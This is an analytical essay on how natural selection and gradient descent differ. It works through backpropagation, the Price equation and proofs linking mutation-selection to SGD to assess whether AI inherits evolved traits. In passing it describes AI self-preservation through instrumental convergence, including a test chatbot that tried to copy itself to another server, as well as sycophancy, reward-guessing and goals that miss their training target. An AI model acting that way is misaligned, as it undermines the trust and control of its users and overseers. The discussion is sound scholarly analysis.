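# Differences between natural selection and gradient descent, and what they mean for predicting AI traits from evolved ones

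## Natural selection, gradient descent and the argument from one to the other

Natural selection changes a population because some heritable variants survive and reproduce more than others. Gradient descent is the standard method of training artificial neural networks. A computer calculates how a network's error depends on each of its adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights), changes each one slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Natural selection produced animal brains, and gradient descent produces nearly all the AI systems now in wide use. Nobody designed either the brains or the AI systems part by part.

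People often predict what AI systems will be like from what animals are like, because animals were for a long time the only intelligent systems anyone could study. They expect AIs to seek power, protect themselves, care about others, or end up with goals other than the one their training aimed at, partly because evolved creatures do. Trait transfer is the inference that a trained system will have a trait because evolved organisms have it. People often resist this inference by pointing to a structural disanalogy, which is a difference in how natural selection and gradient descent work rather than in their data, environment or materials. How much such a difference matters depends on the mechanics of both processes and on which step of the inference it affects.

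### What natural selection requires

The most cited summary comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: the different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations.

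While all three conditions hold, the population will change. They do not specify how traits are inherited, so inheritance could be cultural or genetic, and they do not require a struggle over scarce resources. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than either can use. If one strain divides faster, it becomes the more common of the two by natural selection.

Even bare molecules can meet the conditions for natural selection. Lewontin describes experiments in which Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA in a test tube with an enzyme that copies it. Occasional copying mistakes produced variants. With a chemical that inhibits RNA synthesis in the tube, the original molecule doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, a mutant that starts as one molecule in a thousand becomes as common as the original in about 39 minutes. Without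 the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so their relative numbers stayed the same.

Godfrey-Smith (2007) later clarified in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that the trait has to be heritable, but fitness does not. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller on average even if height no longer affects how many offspring anyone has. Lewontin's later version of the conditions requires only that offspring resemble their parents in the varying traits. Godfrey-Smith also does not require variation to arise at random, and he does not distinguish natural from artificial selection, so his conditions cover a herd whose owner picks the breeding animals.

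Evolutionary change also comes from genetic drift, which is chance change in how common a gene variant is. Course notes from Stanford attribute drift to sampling effects in finite populations, and it is stronger in small ones. If two birds out of ten carry a variant and a storm happens to kill both, the variant disappears even if it was useful. The arguments below also rely on inclusive genetic fitness, the usual answer to what natural selection optimizes. It is an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting its effect on relatives who share them.

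### One step of gradient descent

Boston University's *Neural Networks I*, a set of course notes, works through a single training step on about the smallest network that has all the usual parts. The network takes in one number, x, passes it through one hidden unit, and gives one number as its prediction:

prediction = w₂ × max(0, w₁x + b₁) + b₂

The four parameters are w₁, b₁, w₂ and b₂. The "max" sets the hidden unit's output to zero when the sum inside is negative. With many such units, a network can represent curves as well as straight lines.

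Training needs an example with a known answer, and here x is 1 and the right answer is 0. The parameters start at w₁ = 1, b₁ = 0.5, w₂ = −2 and b₂ = 1, so the hidden unit gives 1.5 and the prediction is −2 × 1.5 + 1 = −2. Training lowers a score called the loss, which is half the square of the difference between the prediction and the right answer. Here the loss is 2.

Gradient descent next computes the slope of the loss for each parameter, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up a little. The slope for w₁ is 4, so raising w₁ from 1 to 1.01 raises the loss by about four times as much, from 2 to 2.0402. The gradient is the full list of these slopes. The algorithm then multiplies each slope by a small constant called the learning rate, here 0.05, and subtracts the result from that slope's parameter.

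| Parameter | Before | Slope of the loss | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| b₁ | 0.5 | 4 | 0.3 |
| w₂ | −2 | −3 | −1.85 |
| b₂ | 1 | −2 | 1.1 |

With the new values, the prediction is −0.935, much closer to 0, and the loss has dropped from 2 to 0.437. All four parameters changed at once, each in proportion to its own slope.

Finding the slopes by nudging one parameter at a time would take at least one extra run of the network per parameter, which is impractical for a model with billions of them. Backpropagation finds them all in one backward sweep, by multiplying the local slopes from the loss back to each parameter. For w₁ these are −2 (the prediction minus the answer), −2 (the value of w₂), 1 (because the hidden unit is active) and 1 (the input), and their product is 4. The sweep takes only a small multiple of the computation of one ordinary run, however many parameters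 there are. Using the whole dataset at every step is extremely inefficient, according to lecture slides in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Neural Networks* (2025), so developers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes the slopes from a few randomly chosen examples.

Language models are trained this way in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and its loss falls as it gives higher probability to the words that come next. Post-training then adjusts the model with examples, feedback or rewards. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer or a series of actions, the outcome gets a score called the reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

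### Trait transfer, premise by premise

Writers who argue from animals to AI seldom lay out every step. Write T for the trait and F for some feature of the process, and the argument is:

1. Evolved organisms have trait T.
2. Feature F of the process that made them explains T.
3. AI training has feature F.
4. So trained systems will tend to have T.

Premise 2 is easy to leave out, but the argument fails without it, because a trait carries over only if whatever produced it also carries over. For example, animals have kidneys because their bodies need to clear waste from the blood. Language models have no such need, so nobody expects them to have kidneys.

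In the case of self-preservation, premise 1 is fairly secure, since animals flee predators and look for food when hungry. The usual explanation is that ancestors who kept themselves alive left more offspring, so whatever in their nervous systems disposed them to stay alive spread through the population. F is then differential survival and reproduction. In the worked example above, however, the gap between the prediction and the right answer determined how far each parameter moved. The network did not have to survive to reach the next example, and there were no rival networks that left fewer copies because they were less inclined to persist. On this description of F, premise 3 is false of gradient descent and the argument fails, which is how a structural disanalogy normally works.

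A defender can describe F more broadly, say as "the process keeps whatever internal machinery scores well", which is true of gradient descent. But this makes premise 2 harder to defend, because machinery that scores well will include a drive for self-preservation only if staying in existence improves the score. It nearly always does for an animal, but it need not for a network that predicts text. The defender needs a description of F that is broad enough to be true of training and still narrow enough to explain the trait, and much of the dispute is over whether there is one.

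Sometimes a disanalogy bears directly on premise 2, by showing that F was never the whole explanation. *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives an example. Someone who had only ever seen biological arms might reason that arms have soft skin and blood because they have to bend and need power, and that a robot arm will therefore have them too. Robot arms do bend and need power, but they have no blood, because the need for power was only part of the explanation for blood. The other part was which structures evolution can easily build. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same is true of honesty and friendship.

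Refuting the argument does not show that its conclusion is false, since there may be other reasons to believe it. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, distinguishes two replies to people who take comfort in AI's lack of an evolutionary past. One is instrumental convergence, the idea that a capable agent would adopt self-preservation as a means because it is useful for almost any goal. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave a version of this reply in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026), where he said that a sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will realize that it has to survive to do what people asked of it. This reasoning does not rely on a comparison with animals, so differences between evolution and training do not undermine it. One of Hinton's examples, a chatbot that he said wanted to survive, gives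 it little support, because the test instructions had told the chatbot to pursue its goal at all costs and had explained how it might copy itself to another server. The other reply is Dan Hendrycks's argument that competition will subject AI systems to natural selection, which would make premise 3 true of the population of AIs, even if not of a single training run.

### The argument in both directions

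Yudkowsky and Soares use trait transfer to predict a harmful outcome, that AI systems will have goals that miss what their makers optimized for. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another supplement to the book, starts with squirrels. Ancestral squirrels with a slight urge to hide nuts survived more winters, and over time the urge became a compulsion. To hide nuts as part of a plan to reproduce, a squirrel would have needed a brain that could understand winter, food, mating and how they are connected, and squirrels had to survive winter long before any such brain existed. Similarly, the human liking for sugar used to lead people to nourishing food but now leads them to junk food. Here T is a set of drives that matched the target only under the conditions in which they formed, and F is that the process keeps whichever mechanism most easily improves measured behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares hold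 that gradient descent has F too, and they suggest that chatbots that flatter their users are already an example, since training often reinforced flattery.

Premise 1 in this version is that people do not pursue what evolution optimized for. Soares defends it in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, arguing that people regularly trade inclusive genetic fitness off against other things they value. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, counters that most people do want a future with many people like themselves in it, which is close to wanting their genes to spread. The essay accepts only a weak conclusion, that selecting things by some criterion can produce something whose goals are not to satisfy that criterion. One example is enough to establish this. The claim that trained systems will *tend* to miss their target is much stronger, and the squirrel and sugar examples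 support it only as well as we can explain why F would have the same effect in a different process.

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in the opposite direction in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. In their view, people who expect intelligent machines to seek power are confusing intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two went together in primates because intelligence helped individuals win status and reproduce. But intelligence is only the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and the goal has to come from elsewhere. In animals it came from natural selection, which built survival and reproduction into the nervous system as instincts. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they didn't need to evolve a survival instinct, and Zador and LeCun thought that without one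 they would have no reason to take over.

They accept premises 1 and 2 of the schema, with natural selection as F, but deny premise 3. They also offer some evidence that F is selection rather than intelligence itself. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear dominance hierarchy, while the males fight because only the strongest get to mate. Among orangutans, too, it is the males who sometimes fight, over females. If intelligence by itself explained dominance, the two sexes of one species should not differ so much. The point is fair, though it rests on a couple of species.

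This does not fully support Zador and LeCun's further conclusion that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set for it. Even if AI lacks the evolutionary source of a drive for power, it could still seek power as a means to something else, as Hinton argues. Their conclusion also assumes that developers can give a system the goal they intend, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt. The lack of an evolutionary past also has a drawback, because if AI systems do not inherit the dominance drives of primates, they do not inherit primate sympathy either. In a third supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves use the differences between natural selection and gradient descent to argue that human kindness will not reappear in AI by default. This is consistent with their argument about missed goals if F is a very general feature of optimization in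 that argument and something peculiar to evolution in the argument about kindness, though it is open to question whether they have picked the right F in each case.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared the two sets of pressures item by item in November 2025. Animal intelligence, wrote Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, is a single point, or a small cloud, in a large space of possible intelligences, and it comes from one very particular kind of optimization. His two lists do not line up row by row, but they run roughly like this:

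| Pressures on animals, and what they produce | Pressures on language models, and what they produce |
|---|---|
| An embodied self in a dangerous world: a drive to keep the body in balance and stay alive | Imitation of human text: a "shape shifter" that can mimic any part of its training data |
| Natural selection: drives for power, status, dominance and reproduction, with fear, anger and disgust as ready-made survival rules | Reinforcement learning on sets of problems: an urge to guess what the task is and collect the reward |
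| Social life: models of other minds, bonding, coalitions, a sense of friend and foe | Large-scale tests of which version keeps more users active each day: a craving for approval, and sycophancy |
| Trade-offs between exploring and exploiting: curiosity, play, models of the world | Failure at a task does not mean death: less pressure towards general ability, so an uneven mix of strengths and gaps |

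Karpathy mentions that brains and language models also differ in their materials and learning algorithms, but he considers the difference in what each process optimizes the most important. So his main objection to premise 3 is about the objective rather than the structure of the process. On his account, an evolutionary process that selected for upvotes would also produce flatterers. He still explains traits by the pressures that produced them, but he replaces natural selection with a process he calls commercial evolution. His short post reports no experiments, and each link from a pressure to a trait is his judgement.

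Karpathy also notices that language models learn from the writing of humans, who are evolved animals. This complicates the claim that AI has no evolutionary past. In an October 2025 interview excerpted by Willison (2025), Karpathy said that developers are building something more like ghosts or spirits than animals, because the training works by imitating people and not by evolution. A model trained to imitate creatures that fear death may well write as if it feared death, regardless of how closely its training resembles natural selection. It would have acquired that trait through the data, and comparing the two processes cannot settle how far the trait extends.

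### Four structural differences

Both processes have an outer layer, which searches over systems, and an inner layer, which is the learning or problem-solving done by the system that the search finds. Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, gives the example of an AI that plays Pac-Man. The inner layer takes in the pixels and chooses moves, and the outer layer, probably some form of gradient descent, edits the inner layer so that it plays better. In humans, the outer layer is natural selection and the inner layer is the brain.

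Four differences come up most often in arguments over trait transfer:

- Natural selection changes the make-up of a population of reproducing individuals, whereas gradient descent adjusts one model.
- Evolution selects brains that learn for themselves, and what each animal learns is lost at its death, as Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, stresses, while gradient descent writes what it learns straight into the network that people will go on to use.
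- The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes by Yudkowsky and Soares's figure, far too little to specify every connection in the brain it builds (the genomic bottleneck), and gradient descent sets every parameter directly.
- The two processes assign credit differently: natural selection depends on how many descendants a whole organism leaves, and backpropagation computes a separate slope for each parameter.

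## How far the two processes share the same mathematics

Under certain conditions, natural selection and gradient descent change things by the same rule, even though they differ in all four ways. One equation gives both the change in a population's average trait and the change in a network's parameters, and since 2020 several papers have proved that particular kinds of mutation and selection amount to gradient descent with added noise. A defender of trait transfer could use these results to support premise 3, the claim that AI training shares the feature that gave animals the trait, but how much they support it depends on what the proofs assume.

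### The Price equation

Suppose half the birds in a population have beaks 8 millimetres long and half have beaks 12 millimetres long. The mean is 10, and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 4. Suppose also that relative fitness, a bird's number of offspring divided by the population average, rises by 0.05 per millimetre of beak length, so that it is 0.9 for short beaks and 1.1 for long ones. If offspring have beaks the same length as their parents', 45% of the next generation will have short beaks and 55% will have long ones, and the mean will be 10.2.

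The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, splits any such change in a mean into two parts:

change in mean θ = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

Here θ is the trait and w is relative fitness (nothing to do with the weights w₁ and w₂ of a network). Cov is the covariance, which measures how strongly two quantities rise and fall together, and E is an average over the population. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives it in a few lines:

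1. Type i makes up a share qᵢ of the population and has trait value θᵢ, so the mean is the sum of qᵢθᵢ over all types.
2. One generation later its share is wᵢqᵢ, because relative fitness is the factor by which a type's share grows. Its trait value may have changed too, to θᵢ + Δθᵢ.
3. The new mean minus the old one is therefore the sum of qᵢ(wᵢ − 1)θᵢ plus the sum of qᵢwᵢΔθᵢ.
4. Relative fitness averages 1, so the first sum is the covariance of w and θ. The second is the average of wΔθ.

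The first term is the effect of some types leaving more offspring than others. For the birds it is 0.2, which is the whole shift. The second term covers everything that makes offspring differ from their parents. Suppose beak length depends only on what a chick eats, so that every brood averages 10 millimetres. Short-beaked birds then have offspring whose beaks average 2 millimetres longer than their own, and long-beaked birds have offspring whose beaks average 2 millimetres shorter. The second term is ½ × 0.9 × 2 − ½ × 1.1 × 2 = −0.2, which cancels the first. This illustrates Lewontin's heredity condition, because without inheritance, differences in fitness do not change the mean.

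### Frank's law and the gradient step

Frank next fits a straight line to fitness plotted against the trait. The covariance equals the slope of that line times the variance, here 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. With several traits there is one slope for each, and a covariance matrix replaces the single variance. The matrix is a grid of numbers with each trait's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of traits in the other cells. Frank adds a noise term and writes the whole change as

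Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

| Symbol | In natural selection | In the training of a network |
|---|---|---|
| f, the force | How steeply relative fitness rises with each trait | How steeply performance (the loss with its sign reversed) rises with each parameter |
| M, the metric | The population's covariance matrix | In plain gradient descent, one constant learning rate for every parameter |
| b, the bias | Changes in the trait values themselves, such as mutation that leans one way | Momentum from earlier steps, or a rule that pulls parameters towards zero |
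| ξ, the noise | Genetic drift | The luck of which examples a step uses |

Frank gets from a population to a single network by letting the population cluster ever more tightly around its mean. In the limit, the slope of the fitted line becomes the ordinary gradient at one point. The variance is then zero, so it can no longer supply M. In plain gradient descent, M is the learning rate the developer chose. If a parameter has a slope of 0.05 and the learning rate is 4, the step is 0.2, the same as the shift in the birds' beaks.

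Natural selection and gradient descent no longer match once a second trait can vary. In the table, the birds' wings can vary as well as their beaks, and gradient descent treats beak length and wing length as two parameters with a learning rate of 4.

| Situation | Slopes (beak, wing) | Change under selection | Change under gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wings have no heritable variation | 0.05, 0.2 | +0.2, 0 | +0.2, +0.8 |
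| Wings have variance 1 and covariance 1.5 with beaks | 0.05, 0 | +0.2, +0.075 | +0.2, 0 |
| The same, but longer wings do harm | 0.05, −0.04 | +0.14, +0.035 | +0.2, −0.16 |

In the first row, longer wings would help four times as much as longer beaks, but selection cannot lengthen them because no bird has longer wings to pass on. Gradient descent would lengthen them, because it can calculate that longer wings would help without needing existing variants. In the second row, wing length has no effect on fitness, yet wings grow because birds with long beaks also tend to have long wings. In the third row, the effect of this correlation is strong enough to lengthen the wings even though shorter ones would be better, and it also slows the growth of the beaks.

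Selection also reduces its own M. After one generation the variance in beak length has fallen from 4 to 3.96, since the two types are no longer equally common, and strong selection would reduce it much faster. Mutation has to restore the variation for the population to keep changing at the same speed. A learning rate falls only if the developer lowers it. Engineers who use evolutionary algorithms often avoid the problem too. Unlike biological mutation, CMA-ES, a popular method that Frank describes, keeps reshaping the variation among its trial solutions so that it stays large in promising directions.

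Trained networks can pick up useless or harmful by-products, as evolved organisms do. The table might suggest otherwise because θ stands for traits in the biological case but for parameters in networks. People want to predict a network's behaviour rather than its parameter values, and one parameter can affect many behaviours. Suppose behaviour A is the sum of two parameters, p and q, and behaviour B equals p alone. Training rewards only A, with a slope of 0.05, and the learning rate is again 4. Both parameters rise by 0.2, so A rises by 0.4 and B rises by 0.2, although nothing rewarded B. But shared parameters determine which of a network's behaviours change together, whereas in animals this depends on which traits vary together in the population, and there is no general reason for the two patterns to match.

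Frank presents the law that both processes fit as a way of dividing change into parts, not as an empirical hypothesis. The law also covers Newton's method for finding the top of a curve, and Bayesian updating, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that the law classifies algorithms without showing which evolutionary mechanism, if any, would produce them. This is a serious limitation for trait transfer. If the feature F in the argument is "changes according to Mf + b + ξ", premise 3 is true, but Bayesian updating has the same feature, and no one expects it to produce a drive for status. Premise 2 would then fail, because a feature that so many processes share cannot explain a trait that so few of them produce.

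### Proofs that trial and error can follow a gradient

The other results prove that, for specific procedures of random mutation and selection, the steps are on average gradient steps. A simple model shows why. A parent's genome is a list of continuous numbers, and its offspring's genome differs from it by tiny random amounts. Either the offspring or an unmutated copy of the parent survives, with better odds for the fitter of the two. Mutations are equally likely in every direction, so each one has an equally likely opposite. If one raises fitness a little, the other lowers it by almost the same amount, and the one that raises fitness is more likely to survive. Averaged over all such pairs, the step points in the direction in which fitness increases fastest.

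This reasoning extends to a larger population if mutations are so rare that each spreads to everyone or dies out before the next appears. It can also extend to populations where many mutations circulate at once, if individuals exchange genes and the genes eventually mix through the whole population. The population therefore can't split into separate species. In every version, the fitness of a given genome has to stay fixed.

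Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, work out a case of this kind for neural networks. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Start with one network and calculate its loss.
2. Add a small random number to every parameter, drawn from a bell curve with variance σ².
3. If the loss has not risen, keep the change. If it has risen by ΔU, keep the change with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise restore the old network.
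4. Repeat.

The number β controls how readily the procedure rejects harmful mutations. The procedure always keeps helpful mutations and rejects a slightly harmful one with a probability of about β times the harm. If it kept every mutation, the random changes would average out to zero, so the network's average movement comes entirely from rejecting harmful ones. In the limit of small mutations, the network follows gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise with variance σ² at every step. The factor of ½ appears because half of all mutations are harmful.

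In a single trial, random movement can be much larger than the downhill drift. With σ = 0.001 and β = 100, the learning rate is 0.00005. If the loss has a steady slope of 1 for some parameter, that parameter drifts downhill by 0.00005 per trial, while chance moves it by about 0.001, or 20 times as far. Because the drift accumulates while chance movements partly cancel, the two are about equal after 400 trials. After 40,000, the parameter has drifted by 2, and chance has moved it by about 0.2. Whitelam and colleagues also ran simulations on shallow and deep networks and found that the correspondence can hold for mutations of finite size. They stress that the correspondence needs no population. It does not extend to schemes in which networks exchange information or mutations alter a network's structure.

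A process equivalent to gradient descent with noise can still differ from SGD in two ways. The first is step size. In gradient descent, a slope twice as steep gives a step twice as long. Whether this holds for selection depends on how differences in fitness translate into survival. When Whitelam and colleagues make β infinite, so that no harmful mutation survives, the average step is equally long on gentle and steep slopes.

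The noise also differs. In SGD it comes from the choice of examples and can be correlated across parameters. Suppose two parameters have no effect on the loss over the whole dataset, but their slopes have the same sign as each other on any single example. SGD will move them up or down together at each step, whereas random mutation moves them independently. If the noise in SGD affects what kind of network training produces, a mathematical model of training with the wrong noise could fail to predict that effect, even if its average step is right.

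The result is also close to inevitable. When mutations have no preferred direction and are too small for curvature to matter, the gradient is the only special direction in the problem, so the average step of almost any trial-and-error method will line up with it. We therefore learn little about selection in particular from the fact that it follows a gradient in this limit.

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, start from Gillespie and Orr's mutational landscape model in population genetics. They assume that each individual has one copy of its genome, that selection is strong compared with chance, and that mutations are rare enough to succeed or fail one at a time. Their algorithm tries a number of random changes to a network, scores each on a small batch of examples, and keeps the best. As the number of trials grows and the permitted change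 shrinks, the best change approaches the step that SGD would have taken on the same batch. This partly answers the objection about noise, because the random choice of batch now affects both processes in the same way. But reaching the SGD step takes an unlimited number of trials, and the proof excludes algorithms that combine the results of several trials into one step, as many evolution strategies do.

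The biological model also assumes that evolution starts from a genome that was well adapted until the environment changed. Kucharavy and colleagues point out that this resembles the last stages of training, or adjusting an existing model to a new task, more than training from a random start. If they are right, the comparison with evolution should fit a language model's post-training better than its pretraining.

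### Grimmer's derivation from population genetics

Grimmer objects to the method of Whitelam and colleagues because β is the reciprocal of a temperature, a concept from physics, not population genetics. His own derivation, from May 2026, begins with an asexual population. In each generation, every genotype multiplies in proportion to its fitness, and then blind mutation with variance μ² spreads the population out. If a group of relatives is tightly clustered, its average genotype moves by the group's variance times the slope of log-fitness, so the variance is the group's learning rate.

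For example, a family descended from a single individual starts with no variance, so selection has nothing to act on and the average does not change. Mutation then gives the next generation a variance of μ², the one after that 2μ², and so on. Because the variance keeps growing, the average moves faster with each generation on a constant slope.

The family soon becomes too spread out for the approximation to hold, so Grimmer follows only a random part of it. This part has less variance than the whole, and its average differs from the whole's by a random amount. That random jump is genetic drift, and its variance must equal μ² minus whatever increase in the group's variance the modeller allows. When the learning rate falls, as it does in almost all modern training, the jump's variance must therefore exceed μ². For a learning rate of c/t at step t, it must be μ² + c/(t² + t). The learning rate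 can also never rise by more than μ² in one generation.

Grimmer shows that with noise of this kind, SGD faithfully simulates an evolving lineage, and the changing examples correspond to an environment that differs from one generation to the next. The same is true of many of the more sophisticated optimizers that use a different learning rate in each direction, which correspond to groups that vary more in some directions than in others. This result is stronger than Frank's because it starts from mutation and reproduction and gives the exact conditions the noise must meet.

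The match is weaker than it may look, though. Grimmer can divide the population on paper into groups of whatever shape an optimizer requires, but a real population would not necessarily have that shape. The match also fails for Adam, probably the most widely used optimizer in deep learning. Adam has momentum, so it keeps moving parameters for a while after the slope reaches zero, which selection cannot do. To make Adam fit, Grimmer has to replace the momentum with extra variance in the direction of past progress.

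One of his demonstrations shows how little the shared mathematical form can guarantee. The task is to climb a narrow, curving ridge, a standard test for optimizers. For the theory to apply to a group that varied equally in all directions, the group's variance had to be about 0.000003, far below the mutation variance of 0.0001. Selection had almost no effect and the lineage wandered at random, even though it obeyed the equation for gradient ascent throughout.

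### Whether SGD is a kind of selection

One could argue that gradient descent is a form of selection, instead of proving the reverse. Gradient descent doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions, because a single network is not a population and has no parents or offspring. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) proposes wider conditions that don't require populations or reproduction. A system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the ones just before it.

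His main illustration is a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters, which someone spins once a second to try to get a particular phrase. Spinning all the wheels every time would take about 10²⁵ years. Leaving a wheel alone once it shows the right letter brings the time down to ten minutes or so. The single lock never reproduces, but random variation still leads quickly to a very improbable result.

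Arthur thinks SGD meets the three conditions. The random choice of examples makes the parameters vary. States with a high loss tend to have steep slopes, so they change quickly, while states near an optimum have shallow slopes and last longer. The small learning rate keeps each state similar to the one before it.

He also raises the objection that the variation is not really random because the gradient steers it. He replies that selective breeding steers variation too, and still satisfies Lewontin's conditions. This is unconvincing because a breeder chooses among animals that already exist, and the mutations that made them different were undirected. SGD has no rejected candidates, because it calculates the direction of the change before changing the network. Randomness also plays a different role in the two processes. If a developer used the whole dataset at every step, the variation would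 not be random and Arthur's first condition would fail, but the loss would still go down. Natural selection would run out of variation to select from without random mutation.

Two papers from 2025 instead locate the variation inside the network. According to *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025), a large network starts with many random weight patterns, and training amplifies the ones that reduce error and diminishes the rest. It compares this to the growing brain, which makes too many connections and then prunes the weak ones. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes training in the same way but adds that the cycle does not repeat, since nothing produces fresh variation on top of what has been built. Arthur's definition excludes processes that only filter a fixed stock, such as a stack of ever finer sieves that lets only the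 smallest beads through. If training works this way, SGD would not be cumulative selection under his definition.

Whichever definition one prefers, it gives little reason to expect AI to share evolved traits. Arthur's category also includes the lock, an aspen grove that spreads through its roots and, on some accounts, the Earth's reflectivity, and none of these has acquired a drive to protect itself. The word "persistence" could mislead because it sounds like survival. In SGD it means that a set of parameter values changes slowly because the slope is shallow. A network can persist in this sense without doing anything to avoid being switched off.

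### What the proofs leave out

Most of the formal results assume away the differences that people argue about, most clearly the role of the population. Whitelam and colleagues use no population, and Kucharavy and colleagues have mutations succeed or fail one at a time. Grimmer keeps the population but assumes that an individual's fitness does not depend on what the others are like. Many of the traits that worry or reassure people about AI come from situations in which it does. In Zador and LeCun's example of fights between male elephants, whether a male is strong enough to win depends on the other males. A proof that assumes fixed fitness can apply to beak length in a stable climate, but not to such a contest. The nearest equivalent in AI is self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself and its score depends on how good they are.

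Whitelam and colleagues also leave out the step from genome to brain. They mutate a network's connection strengths directly, whereas a real genome contains instructions for building a brain that then learns. Selection may still follow a gradient in that case, but it would be the gradient of fitness with respect to those instructions. The closest equivalent in AI would be to adjust the settings of a training run, such as its reward or learning rate, rather than the weights it produces.

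The proofs are also exact only for very small changes. A large mutation can carry an organism across a dip in fitness that small uphill steps would never cross. Training doesn't always use very small steps either, and Kucharavy and colleagues cite evidence that large learning rates help networks do well on new data. Finally, proving that the two processes take the same average step doesn't show how much work it takes to find that step by trial and error, which is one of the main differences in how they assign credit.

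Both processes still climb the local slope of whatever score they have, and neither looks ahead. This is enough to support part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about squirrels. Suppose that an urge to hide nuts, a plan to reproduce, and every mixture of these two internal mechanisms led to exactly the same behaviour in every situation that counted towards the score. The slope between the urge and the plan would then be zero, so the score would not push either process towards the plan. Both processes can therefore end up with a mechanism that matches the target only where the score was measured.

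In Frank's terms, f is zero along the direction that separates the tied mechanisms, so which one a system ends up with depends on the starting point, on drag from other traits through M, on b and on the noise. Natural selection and gradient descent differ in exactly these parts of the equation. The shared mathematics therefore supports the weak conclusion that optimizing for a target can produce something with other goals. It does not show that a trained network would end up with the same substitutes as a squirrel or a human, whether those are a craving for power or a concern for others.

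## Populations of reproducing individuals versus one model being adjusted

The proofs that link natural selection to gradient descent mostly leave out how individuals in a population affect one another. According to biologists, animals fight for dominance, compete for status, help relatives and return favours because each animal's success depends on what others of its kind do. A training run, however, adjusts a single model. If nothing in the run has the same effect as those other animals, premise 3 of the transfer argument fails for all of these traits, both kind and harmful.

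### What changes in each process

Natural selection changes how common each type is in a population. It doesn't change the types themselves, though mutation can add new ones. Gradient descent changes a single list of parameter values. Each step overwrites the list, and the old values are kept only if the developer saved a copy. The network doesn't compete with other networks for its place, get half of its values from a mate, or produce offspring.

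In a population, a trait becomes more common when its carriers leave more descendants than everyone else, whether by finding more food or by injuring their neighbours. In a training run there is only one model, and a disposition grows stronger if a little more of it would have improved the model's score, or if it shares parameters with something else that would have improved the score.

### What only a population supplies

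Because fitness is relative, an animal with three offspring increases its share of the next generation if the others average two and decreases it if they average four. It can therefore benefit from holding rivals back as well as from doing better itself. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the example of male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. He cites an estimate that a quarter of cub deaths are infanticides. Status-seeking has a similar explanation, because rank is relative by definition and brings food and mates. The loss in ordinary training is absolute, so a network whose loss falls from 2 to 0.437 has improved by that much regardless of how other networks perform.

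Some reinforcement learning uses relative scores. In GRPO, a widely used method, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's credit depends on how it compares with the others. But all the answers come from the same parameters, and training adjusts those parameters using the good and bad answers together. The model also writes each answer separately, so an answer cannot get more credit by making another one worse.

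Payoffs can also depend on how common each kind of behaviour is, which biologists call frequency dependence. The standard model of fighting is the hawk–dove game. Two animals meet over food worth two extra offspring. Two doves share it, and a dove that meets a hawk leaves. Two hawks fight until one takes the food and the other suffers an injury that costs it six offspring. The average payoffs are:

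| | Meeting a hawk | Meeting a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −2 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

A lone hawk among doves gets 2 from every meeting while the doves get 1, so hawks spread. As they spread, they meet each other more often. When a share p of the population are hawks, a hawk averages 2 − 4p and a dove 1 − p. These are equal when p is one third, and selection holds the population there. The average payoff, 1 − 3p², is then two thirds, down from 1 when all the animals were doves.

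Now suppose a developer trains one network that plays both sides of every meeting. It fights with probability p, and its reward is the average payoff of the two sides, 1 − 3p². The slope of this reward is −6p, which is negative whenever p is above zero, so training reduces fighting until there is none. In the same game, selection favours a hawk for what it takes from doves, but the network's reward also includes what the doves lose.

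Reciprocity depends on others too. Returning favours pays only if animals meet repeatedly and enough of them return favours as well.

A gene that makes its carrier help a relative can spread even if helping leaves the carrier with fewer offspring, because the relative may carry the same gene. The usual condition is Hamilton's rule, rb > c, where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the relative gains, and r is how closely related they are (½ for full siblings, ⅛ for first cousins). Giving up one offspring so that a sibling can have three more satisfies the rule (½ × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1), but doing the same for a cousin does not (⅛ × 3 = 0.375). Altruism can't evolve this way in a single training run, because there is no second network that shares the first one's parameters and could receive the benefit.

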